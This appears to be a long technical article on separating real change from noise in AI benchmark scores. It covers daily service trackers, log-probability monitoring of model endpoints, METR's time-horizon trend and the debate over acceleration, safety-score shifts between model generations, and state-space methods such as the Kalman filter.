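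A better test of the fluctuations would compare their size with the expected noise. Over 15 days, the scores of an unchanged model should have a standard deviation between 0.63 and 1.37 times the true noise level in 95% of cases. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, that range is about 3.0 to 6.4 points. A larger value would suggest a source of variation other than prediction noise. The test isn't very sensitive, because real daily variation would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the noise, or almost 6 points for DeepSeek, to be detected 80% of the time.

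An unusually large value could still come from the service or the answer format rather than the model's ability. GardenBench marks answers that take longer than five minutes as wrong, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded this limit on 8% of its attempts. If that share rose from 4% one day to 12% the next, the model's score would fall by about 5 points, even if its completed answers were as good as before. GardenBench also marks a correct answer as wrong if the model adds an explanation, which Anthropic's models often did.

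### A dip before an announcement

One episode from a trial run in July 2026 seems to support daily testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the fall, and that similar changes could explain the fluctuations in August.

The score on 26 July was the model's highest so far, at almost 75%. The best of seven daily scores from an unchanged model is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the true score. With noise of 2.3 points, the next score should be about 3 points lower, even if the model doesn't change. Command A+, from a different company, also fell on 27 July, below two models that it had beaten the day before. That could be a coincidence too, but it makes a cause specific to OpenAI less likely.

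The announcement is weak confirmation because it doesn't establish when OpenAI began to use the altered model or whether all requests switched to it at once. OpenAI also presented the alteration as an improvement. Such a change can still make a model worse on some questions, but the announcement alone is no reason to expect lower scores.

A decline that began on the day of the switch and lasted until the next change would be stronger evidence. If the same few questions passed every day before the switch and failed every day after it, noise would be an unlikely explanation, even if the total score moved by only 2 or 3 points.

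Repeating the test on a suspicious day would also help, but only if the testers do so before the service changes again. They would need about nine runs on each day to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall between two days. GardenBench costs about $50 to run on all of its models together, so nine runs on one model are affordable. But nobody knows in advance which day will serve as the comparison, so the testers would have to do several runs regularly.

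### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim that a deployed model got worse dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They found that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues.

The reported fall was larger in the first version of the study, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but that test used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that such a test cannot distinguish mathematical ability from a habit of answering "yes". They tested numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly "not prime". In their view, both versions were poor at identifying primes.

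Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added an equal number of non-primes, which produced the scores of 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so the June score is about what such a model would get. The March score is too high to be explained this way, so the revised test suggests a real loss of accuracy on these questions with that wording. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics in general.

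Random noise played almost no part in this dispute, because with 500 primes and 500 non-primes, a fall of 33 points is many times the standard error. The original mistake was a one-sided selection of items, and more primes would only have made the misleading result more precise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions, so this was not a case of a company secretly changing a model.

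### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much more sensitive way to detect changes. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The method sends the letter "x" to the model, requests one token in reply, and records these log probabilities.

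Reading a token's log probability avoids most of the noise in pass/fail tests. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 60% to 60.5%. A tester who saw only the tokens the model chose would need about 150,000 replies each from before and after the update to detect the change reliably. A service that reports log probabilities gives the figure directly. The figure still fluctuates a little with the server's arithmetic, so the method averages repeated readings.

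To compare two periods, the tester averages the log probability of each token in each period, takes the absolute differences, and averages them over all tokens:

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second period. If a token drops out of the reported list in one reading, the method substitutes the lowest log probability on that list. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the readings between the two periods many times and recalculates it.

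Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by briefly retraining a model, deleting a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The method could detect a single step of ordinary retraining, but a lighter form of retraining called LoRA was harder to detect.

| Method | Chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
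|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies | 67.0% | $146 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column. The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is lower cost. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran a conventional benchmark on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

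The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, so the same open model can appear several times. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of these also appeared at a paid endpoint for the same model, so there were slightly fewer separate events. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights.

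The rule for these alarms was far stricter than the laboratory test. It compared the latest 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them, and required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The strictness was reasonable because the monitoring covered a combined 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hours, and an hourly test at the 5% level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms.

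Because the rule is strict, the 37 alarms also provide little information about small changes. The method raised no alarms at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which rules out large, sudden shifts in the replies to "x" but not a brief retraining of the kind detected in the laboratory. A gradual change could also go undetected, since each day would differ only slightly from the one before. A change that lasted two hours would move a 24-hour average by only a twelfth of its size.

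Nobody has confirmed the suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the early ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The shifts are so large and sudden that chance is an unlikely explanation. A provider might have replaced the model, compressed it to save money, or moved it to different hardware.

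The method cannot show whether the model got better or worse, because S adds up absolute differences and a reply to a single letter has no right or wrong answer. In one case, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text.

Quality can also decline without any change in these probabilities. A provider could shorten the model's answers without affecting the first token. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the software around the model, and Anthropic reported that they did not affect its API, which developers use to reach the model directly. A tracker that sent "x" through the API would have missed the decline, which a large enough benchmark run in Claude Code itself could have caught.

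The method needs log probabilities, which many services don't return. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require replies of at least 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes the method more expensive there. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring requests and return old values.

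Where log probabilities are available, they can show when a model changed. The tester then doesn't have to search many dates for the change, so the benchmark comparison no longer needs the stricter significance threshold that such a search requires. With 1,400 runs on each side of the change, and under the assumptions of the earlier table, the smallest significant fall in score is then 2.6 points instead of about 4.

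## Trends across model releases

Questions that separated the models of 2019 are trivial for those of 2026, so a chart of progress over several years can't use the same questions throughout, as a daily tracker of one service can for months. METR addresses this by rating tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, a scale wide enough to cover all of these models. Its chart of time horizons against release dates is among the most quoted evidence on how fast AI is improving.

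### From pass/fail results to a trend line

METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from about a second to at most 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times hired professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without a reliable time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

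Each model attempts every task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's passes and fails:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of a pass, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the pass rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Solving for t at p = 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks from four single-task families.

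The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. The line is fitted to models that set a record at release, and selecting them this way favours lucky scores (see the section on trend slopes). The fit also gives these models equal weight, however uncertain their horizons.

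Giving models more attempts at the same tasks does little to make time-horizon estimates more precise. GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that for 83% of pairs of model and task, every attempt had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and had the pass rates predicted by a curve like METR's. Much of the noise is therefore data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks and which only more tasks can reduce.

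### Few long tasks, wide intervals

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the test.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it passes half the time, to estimate that horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If a model always passes some of these and always fails the others, its pass rate on them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Opus 4.6's pass rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and its 80% horizon is little more than an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. With a curve this shallow, a 9-point error in the pass rate moves the 50% horizon by a factor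 of about 1.8. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because few tasks are hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

In a note from March 2026, METR tested how far single choices in the analysis move the result.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
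|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 hours |
| A different but reasonable curve | down to about 8 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. For most other models, it changes the horizon by 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, it passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

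In the third row, extra passes unexpectedly shorten the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Turning those failures into passes makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon.

All the changes in the table shorten the horizon, which suggests that 12 hours is too high and not just imprecise. METR gives a reason to expect this. Expert estimates of task length have large errors, with only four out of five within a factor of four of the true length, and the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. METR's attempt to extrapolate to error-free lengths suggests that the leading models' horizons would fall by around 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is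 possible. Even so, METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, and most of the alternative results fall within the published intervals.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier

The horizons span such a large range that even big errors in single points have little effect on a long trend. In a January 2026 note, METR says it hardly matters whether the horizon of GPT-2, a model from early 2019, is half a second or three seconds. A line drawn through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, seven years apart, would give a doubling time of 5.1 months with the shorter horizon and 6.1 months with the longer one. The sixfold uncertainty in the horizon changes the doubling time by about 20%, and including the other models on the chart reduces this difference further.

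Adding the same error to every score does not change the slope of a trend, and multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change it on a logarithmic scale. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, the whole line would move up by one doubling, and a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would be wrong by one doubling time. A tenfold error in every task length would shift the forecast by only 3.3 doubling times, or about two years at the long-run pace of seven months per doubling.

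The models attempt the same tasks, so part of the noise in the data cancels out when they are compared. METR therefore considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, although differences of 10% or 20% still mean little.

Correcting one score changes the estimated trend more in a shorter series. Suppose a series has ten evenly spaced releases over two years and a doubling time of four months. Lowering the last horizon by 40%, as the private tasks did for Opus 4.6, lengthens the doubling time to about 4.3 months. With five releases over one year, the same correction lengthens it to five months.

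*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the stability of the doubling time by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through both stages. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an attempt abandoned after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

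Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, which would compress the scale. For example, if the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the four-minute ones, models that progressed from four minutes to eight hours would have gained 7.9 doublings on a consistent scale, not 6.9. The true pace would then be about 14% faster than the measured one. METR argues in its note that such errors matter little because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That holds for the trend since 2019, but a two-year trend covers a much smaller part of the scale, so the same error has a larger effect.

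### Four curves through the same points

A stable doubling time describes past growth, so an analyst who uses it to forecast must also decide whether the line will stay straight. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model that jointly estimates the AI models' abilities, the difficulty of each task and the growth of ability over time. In this model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's curve includes only their length.

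Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, which corresponds to exponentially growing horizons, a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fitted METR's data almost equally well, including results that Moss's accuracy measure treated as unseen. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The table shows when each shape would bring the 50% horizon to one month and to 125 years of human work.

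| Growth of ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates ten months apart for reaching one month, and dates two and a half years apart for reaching 125 years. The intervals around these dates are wide, but Moss still considers them too narrow because the model treats the human times as known exactly.

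The power law can bend either way, and its estimated exponent was evidence against growth slower than exponential. But the S-shaped curve, which must eventually slow down, fitted just as well. The direction in which the trend appears to bend therefore depends on which family of curves the analyst chooses. A METR researcher replied that data since 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the shapes still fitted about equally well, and all of them fitted poorly around a visible kink in 2024 or so.

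Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For one leading model, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5 minutes. Moss initially thought this was because METR's method described tasks of average difficulty for their length, but withdrew that explanation after METR researchers pointed out that the logistic curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Part of the gap between Moss's figures and METR's probably arises because some task lengths are estimates, and Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement is much more about the height of the 80% line than about its slope.

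### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models and all 228 tasks. In place of the logarithm of task length, they put a flexible curve f, which may rise at different speeds but never falls:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

The ability α varies by model, while a shared function f, estimated from the data, describes how much harder a task becomes as it gets longer. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

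The flexible curve predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For single models, the difference was usually too small to distinguish from chance. Moss had found little curvature in the same relationship, which is compatible with a flat stretch covering only a small part of the scale.

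The flat stretch distorts METR's trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability α itself and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The series match because a model's α depends on its results on every task, and the straight line fits the whole range well enough to get α nearly right. The published trend is therefore a good record of ability as these tasks measure it, but its vertical axis is misleading when read as human working time, mainly between 2 and 30 minutes.

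Adding longer tasks could create new flat or steep stretches in the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Including tasks that the leading models fail should narrow the error in the estimates for those models. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the accuracy of the newest points depends even more on experts' guesses.

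### Has progress sped up since 2024?

METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with the current 228 and recalculated the trend for several periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
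| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The acceleration appears with both sets of tasks, but the new tasks make it look larger. With them, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The pace since 2023 is about a quarter faster with the new tasks, close to the stretch of 1.21 that Costa found between the two versions. The figures for 2019 agree because METR did not retest the earliest models and kept their old horizons in both columns.

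Errors in the lengths of long tasks could also produce a false acceleration. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and experts estimated the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if those estimates were systematically wrong, the apparent speed-up in 2025 would be wrong as well.

Misjudged task lengths could exaggerate the acceleration considerably, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, as a rough calculation shows. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a 64-fold increase in 18 months. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would have risen sevenfold. Errors in task length would explain the whole difference only if METR had overstated the lengths of tasks around five hours by a factor of nine relative to tasks around five minutes.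 An error by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between two people in ErnestScribbler's analysis, would explain a little over a third of the excess doublings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to provide independent support. It builds on a scale by Ho and colleagues that assigns a difficulty to each of many benchmarks and an ability to each model. The index does not use human working times, so errors in METR's task lengths cannot affect it. Ho and colleagues also found an acceleration in 2024, although their method is prone to false alarms.

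Nguyen and Fithian note that the index's breadth makes it less meaningful, because its points do not correspond to anything outside the benchmarks. This matters for judging acceleration, because progress that is steady on one scale speeds up on another that stretches the top of the range, and no external measure shows which scale is right. The index uses a logistic curve to set how much ability a gain from 80% to 90% represents compared with a gain from 20% to 30%.

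Epoch's index and METR's 80% horizon nevertheless move together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it would be if the two measures' errors were independent. Both depend heavily on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, in late 2024. If this kind of training improves performance on gradable tasks more than on other work, both measures will start rising faster at the same time, even if ability on other work grows as before.

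A critic of METR's chart made a similar argument on Transformer, an AI news site, about METR's finding that horizons grow at similar rates in different fields. Many of those horizons also rest on guessed task lengths, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train for all of them. The critic sees "too many correlated sources of error" for the agreement to count as confirmation. The argument applies only partly to Epoch's index, which doesn't use task lengths.

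METR's researchers accept that automatic grading is a problem. One of them wrote in January that to avoid overestimating real-world ability at all, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. The November update offers some evidence of a gap between measured and real-world ability. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

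These results show that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement, but not that they are improving more slowly at it. Showing that would require results on the same kind of task across several releases. Naam tries to provide this evidence with figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes, while an estimate based on Epoch's index and METR's horizons is 33 times as long. A constant gap between the two would not affect the trend, but Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

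That comparison has its own weakness, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the model. When a new model comes out, they may give it tasks of the same length that are vaguer or harder than those they would have given the old one. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the model's ability. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem but measure only one kind of work.

### A faster year at Anthropic

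The dispute became more important in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold (range 1.3 to 3) and attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

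A ratio of two slopes is sensitive to the slower one. METR acknowledges that growth before the break may have been unusually low. If normal growth were 25% higher than in the comparison period, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. The comparison also has only about a year of data after October 2025. If anyone chose that month after seeing the scores, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, as it would be after any search for a turning point.

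A single jump in scores, for instance from a much larger model, raises the fitted slope but gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, the company's largest model family, but that adding unreleased models makes this explanation untenable and raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

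dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found a middle position. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the points well. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less evidence than their number suggests, because whatever made one version score well probably helped the other too.

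Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Moss, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler could find weaknesses in the time horizons because METR publishes the results of the attempts, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the 1.9 figure in the same way.

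The evidence that progress has accelerated since 2024 is fairly strong for tasks that a computer can grade. The acceleration appears in two measures with different scales, and plausible errors in task length would not eliminate it. Its size is much less certain, and neither measure shows whether progress on other kinds of work has accelerated as much.

### Safety scores between generations

Nobody expects safety scores to rise steadily. *The Moving Target*, the July 2026 audit of trust benchmarks, tested whether scores carry over from one model generation to the next. The average absolute change across four model families was 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in simulations with no underlying change.

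Noise of that size explains little of the result. If the changes and the noise both follow a bell curve, removing the noise lowers the average change only from 8.0 to about 7.7 points. A safety score for one generation therefore poorly predicts the next generation's score, at least on the audit's 200 items.

The simulation, however, treats the items as independent. This is reasonable for a model that hasn't changed, because chance variation in one answer rarely affects another. But two generations are different models, and they can be equally safe overall while responding differently to particular kinds of request. If the new model refuses every request with a certain wording, the results for all the items that use that wording change together. The score then moves by several points, even if an opposite change on requests outside the test leaves overall safety the same.

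The design effect roughly indicates how strong such links would have to be. Suppose the 200 items form eight groups of 25. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average difference without any overall change would be 4.1 points instead of 2.2. It would reach 8.0 only with a correlation of about 0.5. Correlations that high are possible when items are variations on a template, as in the test of maintenance advice described earlier, but would be surprising in a varied set of questions.

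Independence between items also does not rule out errors that affect all of them. If a new model generation formats its answers differently and the grader misreads some of them, the score changes even though the model may behave just as safely. The simulation does not include such errors, so the whole change would count as real. Reading a sample of the items that switched between pass and fail would show whether the answers themselves had become more or less safe.

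## Statistical models that separate change from noise and rounding

The audit of safety scores compared its 8-point changes with simulations in which nothing had changed. Any tester can run such a simulation with a few lines of code. More elaborate methods estimate the persistence, the trend or the true score. These methods all work much better when the tester knows how large the noise is than when the tester has to infer it from the scores.

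### Simulating a model that never changes

The simulation needs only the scores, the number of items on each date and the rounding rule. The tester calculates the average pass rate over the whole series, draws a random number of passes for each date from a binomial distribution with that pass rate, and rounds the resulting scores as the publisher does. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large an autocorrelation or slope, or how long a run of bad days, chance alone produces.

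Rounding is easy to include this way, even where no simple formula exists. Suppose an unchanged model fails on 0.4% of prompts in a daily safety test with 520 new prompts, and the tester publishes whole percentages. The published failure rate is then 0% on about two days in three and 1% on most of the others. More than half of all 30-day series contain at least three consecutive days with a published rate of 1% or higher.

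*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar comparison to check that training models to judge their own abilities had not changed those abilities. The study labelled each question as within or beyond a model's ability, based on five attempts, and calculated the share of labels that differed after training. Labels also change when an unchanged model repeats the attempts, so the study subtracted the share expected from repetition alone. The remainder was not significantly above zero in any case.

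That result doesn't prove that nothing changed. When the model doesn't change, 5% of simulated series with 50 new items a day for 90 days have a lag 1 autocorrelation above about 0.16. In the running example, where the model does change, the autocorrelation exceeds that threshold only about three times in ten.

The simulation must also match the test. For a fixed set of items, the tester should simulate each item's result using that item's own pass rate. As in the safety audit, if the simulation ignores related items or shared errors, the tester can mistake their effects for a change in the model.

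### Subtracting the noise variance

Independent noise adds to the variance of the scores but not to the covariance between days, so a tester who knows the noise variance σ² can remove it directly. With C₀ for the variance of the observed scores and C₁ for their lag 1 covariance, the corrected persistence is

φ = C₁ / (C₀ − σ²)

In the running example, C₀ is 59, C₁ is 7.2 and σ² is 50, so the corrected estimate is 7.2/(59 − 50), or 0.8, and the bias is gone.

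The corrected autocorrelation is still uncertain. With 100 days of data, the uncorrected autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.1. The correction divides the autocorrelation by 0.15, the share of the variance that is real, which raises the standard error to between 0.6 and 0.7 if the total variance, C₀, is treated as known. Allowing for the error in C₀ raises it to roughly 0.9. In about one series in six, C₀ falls below 50 and the formula gives a meaningless result.

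Larger tests reduce the standard error far more than longer series do. A tester with 50 new items a day would need about 7,500 days to reduce it to 0.1, compared with about 150 days for a tester with 500 new items a day.

The method is also very sensitive to the noise estimate when noise dominates. If the tester in the running example put the noise at 6.5 points instead of 7.1, the corrected persistence would be 0.43. With 5 points, the correct figure for a fixed set of items, it would be 0.21.

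When the noise variance is unknown, a tester can still try several values and see which conclusions hold. Zhang and Yi did this for COVID-19 death rates in four Canadian provinces and found that the estimates and forecasts changed considerably. They point out that the noise variance cannot exceed the observed variance. They also extend the correction to models with several lags by subtracting the noise variance σ² from the variance of each lagged score and leaving the covariances unchanged.

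These corrections need only the variance of the noise. The method of Dedecker and colleagues needs the noise's whole distribution, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the real changes and allows the relationship between one day's true score and the next to be nonlinear. In their simulations it always did better than an estimate that ignored the noise. It might suit a service whose quality changes in abrupt jumps.

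### A hidden score and the Kalman filter

Subtraction corrects one statistic. A state-space model describes the whole series with two equations, one for how the hidden true score evolves and one for how it produces the observed score:

θₜ = μ + φ(θₜ₋₁ − μ) + uₜ

yₜ = θₜ + eₜ

Here μ is the long-run average, q is the variance of the random changes uₜ, and σ² is the variance of the noise eₜ. Replacing μ with a straight line adds a lasting trend, and the trend's error bar then accounts for random changes in the true score.

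If the quantities in the running example are known (μ = 50, φ = 0.8, q = 3.24, σ² = 50 and today's score), the Kalman filter gives the best estimate of today's true score from the scores so far. It works through the series one day at a time and keeps two numbers, the current estimate m and its error variance P.

Before the new score arrives, the filter predicts it from the previous day's estimate:

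predicted score = μ + φ(m − μ)

P⁻ = φ²P + q

After many days of testing, P settles at about 6.4, so P⁻ is 0.64 × 6.4 + 3.24, or 7.3. The filter then compares the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise in the new score. The result is the gain:

G = P⁻ / (P⁻ + σ²) = 7.3 / 57.3 ≈ 0.13

The new estimate moves from the prediction towards the observed score by that fraction of the difference. If the filter predicted 50% and the model scores 44%, the estimate falls by 0.13 × 6 points, to 49.2%. The error variance shrinks to (1 − G)P⁻, which is again 6.4. If the tester skips a day, the filter predicts but does not update.

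A typical error of 2.5 points (the square root of 6.4) is only slightly better than the 3 points from always guessing 50%. With 500 items a day, the gain rises to 0.49 and the typical error falls to 1.6 points. The smoother, a related calculation, also uses later scores to improve the estimate for each past date.

In practice, the tester doesn't know μ, φ, q or σ², and usually estimates them by maximum likelihood. For any set of values, the filter predicts each score and the likely size of the prediction error. The tester can use these to calculate how probable the actual series is, then search for the values that make it most probable.

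### When the scores alone cannot identify the noise

In these equations, real changes differ from noise only in that they carry over to the next day. If φ is zero, nothing carries over, so the data determine only the sum of q and σ², and any division of that sum between the two fits equally well. A milder form of this problem appears whenever φ is small or the series is short.

Schuurman and colleagues simulated 1,000 series for each of a range of conditions, most with 100 time points, and fitted the state-space model by maximum likelihood and by a Bayesian method. Maximum likelihood estimated one of the two variances, usually the noise variance, as exactly zero in 10% to 55% of the series, depending on the condition. A researcher who got a noise estimate of zero might wrongly conclude that the measurements contained no noise and return to the simple model.

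The problem became less common as series got longer, but only slowly. With a true persistence of 0.5 and a noise share of 0.43, a variance estimate was zero in almost 30% of series with 200 points and almost 13% of those with 500.

The Bayesian version gave better intervals than maximum likelihood. It averages over a range of plausible values for each quantity, so it doesn't settle on zero. Its 95% intervals for persistence contained the true value at least 95% of the time until noise reached about three quarters of the variance. With maximum likelihood, coverage fell to 55% when noise made up 95% of the variance. The equivalent ARMA(1,1) model did worse and caught up only at about 500 points, although Schuurman and colleagues had expected it to do better at low persistence because it remains identified when φ is zero. Even the best method left some bias when there was a lot of noise.

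Repeated attempts solve the identification problem because they measure the noise separately. The tester fixes σ² at the measured value and estimates only the other quantities from the scores. *State-space models’ dirty little secrets* (Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues, 2016) tested how much this helps, using simulated series of 100 points with a persistence of 0.7 and real changes from a tenth to ten times the size of the noise. When the model had to estimate everything, its errors in the hidden values were at least 50% larger than necessary in 29.6% of the series. With the noise fixed at its true value, that share fell to 5.0%.

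Some estimates of persistence were still far off, especially when noise was large. Even if the noise is known, we cannot tell how long changes last when there are hardly any to observe, and if a model's true score never changes, any value of φ is compatible with it.

The failures can be hard to see in a single series. Auger-Méthé and colleagues discovered the problem while estimating how much polar bears swim and walk, as opposed to drifting with the ice. The ice data contain large errors, but for three of 15 bears the fitted model put the error close to zero and counted the mistakes in the ice data as extra movement. The bears had all used similar ice, so the difference made no sense. One suggested remedy is to estimate a single error variance for all the bears. Testers who track several models could likewise compare the fitted noise across them and investigate any implausibly small values.

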